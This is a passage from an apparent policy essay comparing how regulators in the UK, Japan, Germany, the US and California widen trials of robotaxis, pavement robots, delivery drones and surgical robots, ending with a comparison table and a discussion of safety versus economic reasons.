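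If each of the 15 cars drives 100 miles a day, the trial will cover about 550,000 miles in a year. Private-hire licensing exists to check drivers, cars and booking companies, so TfL would have to specifically request a record of the drivers' interventions. TfL has reason to request one because the committee heard about hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres.

### Pavement robots in Japan and Germany

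An authority can also widen a test by replacing individual permissions with a general rule. Japan did this for pavement robots. From 2020, companies tested delivery robots under individual road-use permits, at first with a person close by. On 1 April 2023, an amendment to the Road Traffic Act created a category of small, remotely operated vehicles that follow the rules for pedestrians. A robot qualifies if it is at most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, cannot exceed 6 km/h and has an emergency stop button. The operator no longer needs a permit but must notify the prefecture's public safety commission at least a week before starting.

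Parliament passed the law in April 2022, the same month in which Panasonic announced the country's first permit for delivery robots supervised only by a remote operator. Lawmakers therefore probably had hardly any evidence that the robots were safe without a companion. They relied instead on limits that keep the harm from a collision small. A robot at walking pace can still knock down a frail person, but a regulator can judge that risk from physics and a few braking tests, without waiting for robots to travel millions of kilometres.

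Germany, which tested the same kind of robot four years earlier in Hamburg, still relies on individual permits. These permits let the authorities consider the actual street, but each town has to repeat the process. The Innok robot in Regenstauf would not qualify in Japan because it can travel at 8 km/h.

Replacing permits with a general rule that requires only notification means that the company no longer has to justify its trial to the authority. Instead, the authority must find a reason to intervene, which is acceptable only if it learns what goes wrong. A Japanese-style rule in Germany would therefore work better with a duty to report injuries and near misses, which would replace some of the information that authorities now get when they issue permits.

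### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

American drone rules have moved in the same direction, but more slowly. Since 2016 the general rule for small drones has required the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. Operators who wanted to fly out of sight had to ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a waiver or exemption and explain how they would avoid other aircraft and people on the ground. By 2023 the FAA was giving almost 27,000 approvals a year, so each review was either very quick or a serious burden. When an agency keeps granting the same exception on the same conditions, it makes sense to write those conditions into a rule.

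In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule that would tie its scrutiny of drone delivery companies to fleet size. A company could deliver parcels with up to 100 drones under a fairly simple permit. For a larger fleet, it would need a certificate, which requires showing that it has a system for managing safety. The proposal also sorts flights by how many people live below. California's list of ways to widen a trial does not include fleet size.

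During public comment on the draft, private pilots' organisations objected to a clause requiring some crewed aircraft to give way to drones if the aircraft do not broadcast their position. Waivers had largely avoided this conflict because each covered one operator in one place, but the FAA's draft rule would apply to everyone.

### Robotaxis without a steering wheel

On 30 July 2026, the American road safety agency NHTSA exempted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from standards that assume a human driver. Zoox had been offering free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, in cars with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. According to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), the company may charge for rides once it has state and local approval.

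Federal law has traditionally limited such exemptions to two years at a time and 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. A manufacturer can qualify, for example, by showing that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 Zoox cars a year. At that rate it would reach the limit in three months, so it has a strong interest in a permanent change to the rules. NHTSA had already proposed one in June that would allow robotaxis without brake pedals.

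Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained that Zoox had offered promises but no data showing that its cars could operate safely on public roads. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argued that a car without a driver does not need mirrors or wipers. Both may be right, because a car can be just as safe without a mirror that nobody would look into and still be bad at recognising pedestrians. The exemption covers the equipment, and a state such as California has to examine the driving before it allows a commercial service.

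The missing steering wheel also limits what a regulator can do later. One of the DMV's milder sanctions is to require a test driver or another member of staff in the car. In a car without manual controls, that person may be able to press a stop button but cannot steer around an obstacle or drive the car off a level crossing. A regulator should therefore demand better evidence about remote supervision before approving such a design.

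### Surgical robots and the protocol fixed in advance

Medicine has the most orderly way of deciding on a trial's next stage. In the United States, the maker of a new surgical robot can begin with an early feasibility study, often in about ten patients, while engineers are still changing the design. A larger feasibility study may follow, and then a pivotal trial, meant to provide the main evidence for approval. Before each study, the researchers write a protocol that states which patients may take part, what the surgeons will measure and when they must stop. For a pivotal trial, the protocol also fixes the main outcome and the number of patients, so that nobody can choose a more favourable measure after seeing the results.

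A common measure of safety is how often the surgeon has to abandon the robot and finish the operation by hand. If this never happens in the first 30 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3/30, or 10%, by the same calculation as for a road test without accidents. Such a result can justify a larger study, but not general use. Ruling out a rate above 2% would take 150 operations without a single case.

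An ethics committee has to explicitly approve the study. The Food and Drug Administration must also have no objection, and if it does not respond within 30 days, the study may begin. Each patient can also refuse to take part. An independent committee often reviews the results while a large trial is running.

Many surgical robots have reached the American market because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an earlier device, sometimes without a large trial. Surgeons may then use a robot for operations that nobody has studied properly. A randomised trial by Pedro Ramirez and colleagues, published in 2018, compared open and keyhole surgery for early cervical cancer. Surgeons used a robot in about one in six of the keyhole operations. Earlier studies had found that patients recovered faster after keyhole surgery, and many hospitals had adopted it. In the trial, 86% of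 the keyhole group were alive without cancer after four and a half years, compared with 96.5% of the open surgery group. An authority that had looked only at blood loss and days in hospital would have approved keyhole surgery for everybody. The trial included too few robotic operations to judge the robot separately.

Pavement robots could slowly make a street worse for its residents, though they are unlikely to cause harm that takes years to appear in one person. Elderly residents, for instance, might gradually stop using a pavement because robots make them nervous. An accident log would not record this, so the protocol for a street test would have to require counting pedestrians before and during the test.

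### The decisions compared

| Decision | Criteria fixed beforehand | Independent evidence | Size of the next step | Power to reverse | Who may object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC vote, 2023 | Rider safety, not blocked streets | The fire department's log | Whole city, all hours, no fleet cap | Suspension | City and public, without a veto |
| California DMV, 2026 | Miles, but no maximum crash rate | Outside experts may review the safety case | New miles for seven changes, not for more cars | Immediate restriction or suspension | Company can demand a hearing; towns receive notice of driverless tests |
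| British permit | Vehicle assessment; local criteria vary | Vehicle Certification Agency | First permits for 12 to 18 months | Immediate suspension in urgent cases | Licensing authorities can block the permit |
| Japanese pavement robots | Size, speed and stop button | No safety record required | Any number of notified robots | Authorities can intervene against an operator | Residents have no veto |
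| US drone proposal, 2025 | Fleet size, weight, people below | FAA checks makers' declarations | Up to 100 delivery drones on a permit | Suspension or revocation | Anyone could comment on the draft |
| Zoox exemption, 2026 | Safety of the exempted design | NHTSA reviews the company's case | Traditionally up to 2,500 cars a year | Exemption is temporary | Public can comment; states can refuse |
| Surgical trial | Outcome, patient numbers, stopping rule | Ethics and often data committees | From about ten patients to hundreds | Researchers can stop the trial | Each patient can refuse |

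Only the surgical trial normally has criteria for failure set in advance. Among the road cases, California comes closest, but it specifies only how much evidence a company must provide, not how good it must be. A state could specify both by announcing, for example, that a company may not remove the driver if its test drivers had to prevent more than a certain number of collisions in the last 50,000 miles. The first limit would probably be wrong, but the state could revise it publicly, which is harder to do with an official's unstated standard.

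An authority with strong powers to reverse its approval can justify accepting weaker evidence at the start, but only if it learns of problems quickly and the harm is small. Japan's slow robots would do less harm than a lorry. Allowing many people to object doesn't guarantee safety. In Britain, licensing authorities can block a service over parking, but a traffic authority that knows a junction is dangerous can only give its opinion.

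### Safety reasons and other reasons

Regulators seldom decide on safety alone. *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (Lightwood, 2026), the British minister's statement to Parliament, calls safety the highest priority and also praises the scheme for "unlocking growth". The government brought the permits forward by more than a year, ahead of the full Automated Vehicles Act, partly to give companies the confidence to invest. In Japan, a shortage of delivery workers made delivery robots attractive. In June 2025, the White House ordered the FAA to speed up its drone rule because it wanted American companies to lead the industry. These are legitimate reasons to begin a trial or spend public money on one, but they don't make it safer to take the driver out.

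Objections also mix economic and safety concerns. The Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, sued the DMV in August 2026 over the rules for driverless lorries, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). The union alleges that the DMV failed to study the economic effects as the law requires and paid too little attention to the danger for other road users, according to *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批* (铅笔如有神助, 2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Either complaint could succeed without the other. Mishra (2026) recalls that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill against driverless heavy lorries in 2023, so the union had already lost the political argument once before it sued.

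Private-hire drivers in London told the Assembly's committee that they feared for their livelihoods. A city may reasonably slow a service down or pay for retraining to protect them, but it should state that reason. If it calls the delay a safety measure, the company will respond with crash statistics, which can't show whether a fleet of 15 cars or 1,500 is fair to the drivers.

When an authority decides the future of a trial, it can record its commercial and safety reasons separately. Hermes ended the Hamburg trial because the robots were unprofitable, so a later reader of the file should not take the ending as a sign of danger. Mistaking commercial success for evidence of safety is more serious. If a town renews a permit because the supermarket is pleased with its deliveries, but records only that the trial was a success, the next town may believe that the robot has been shown to be safe.
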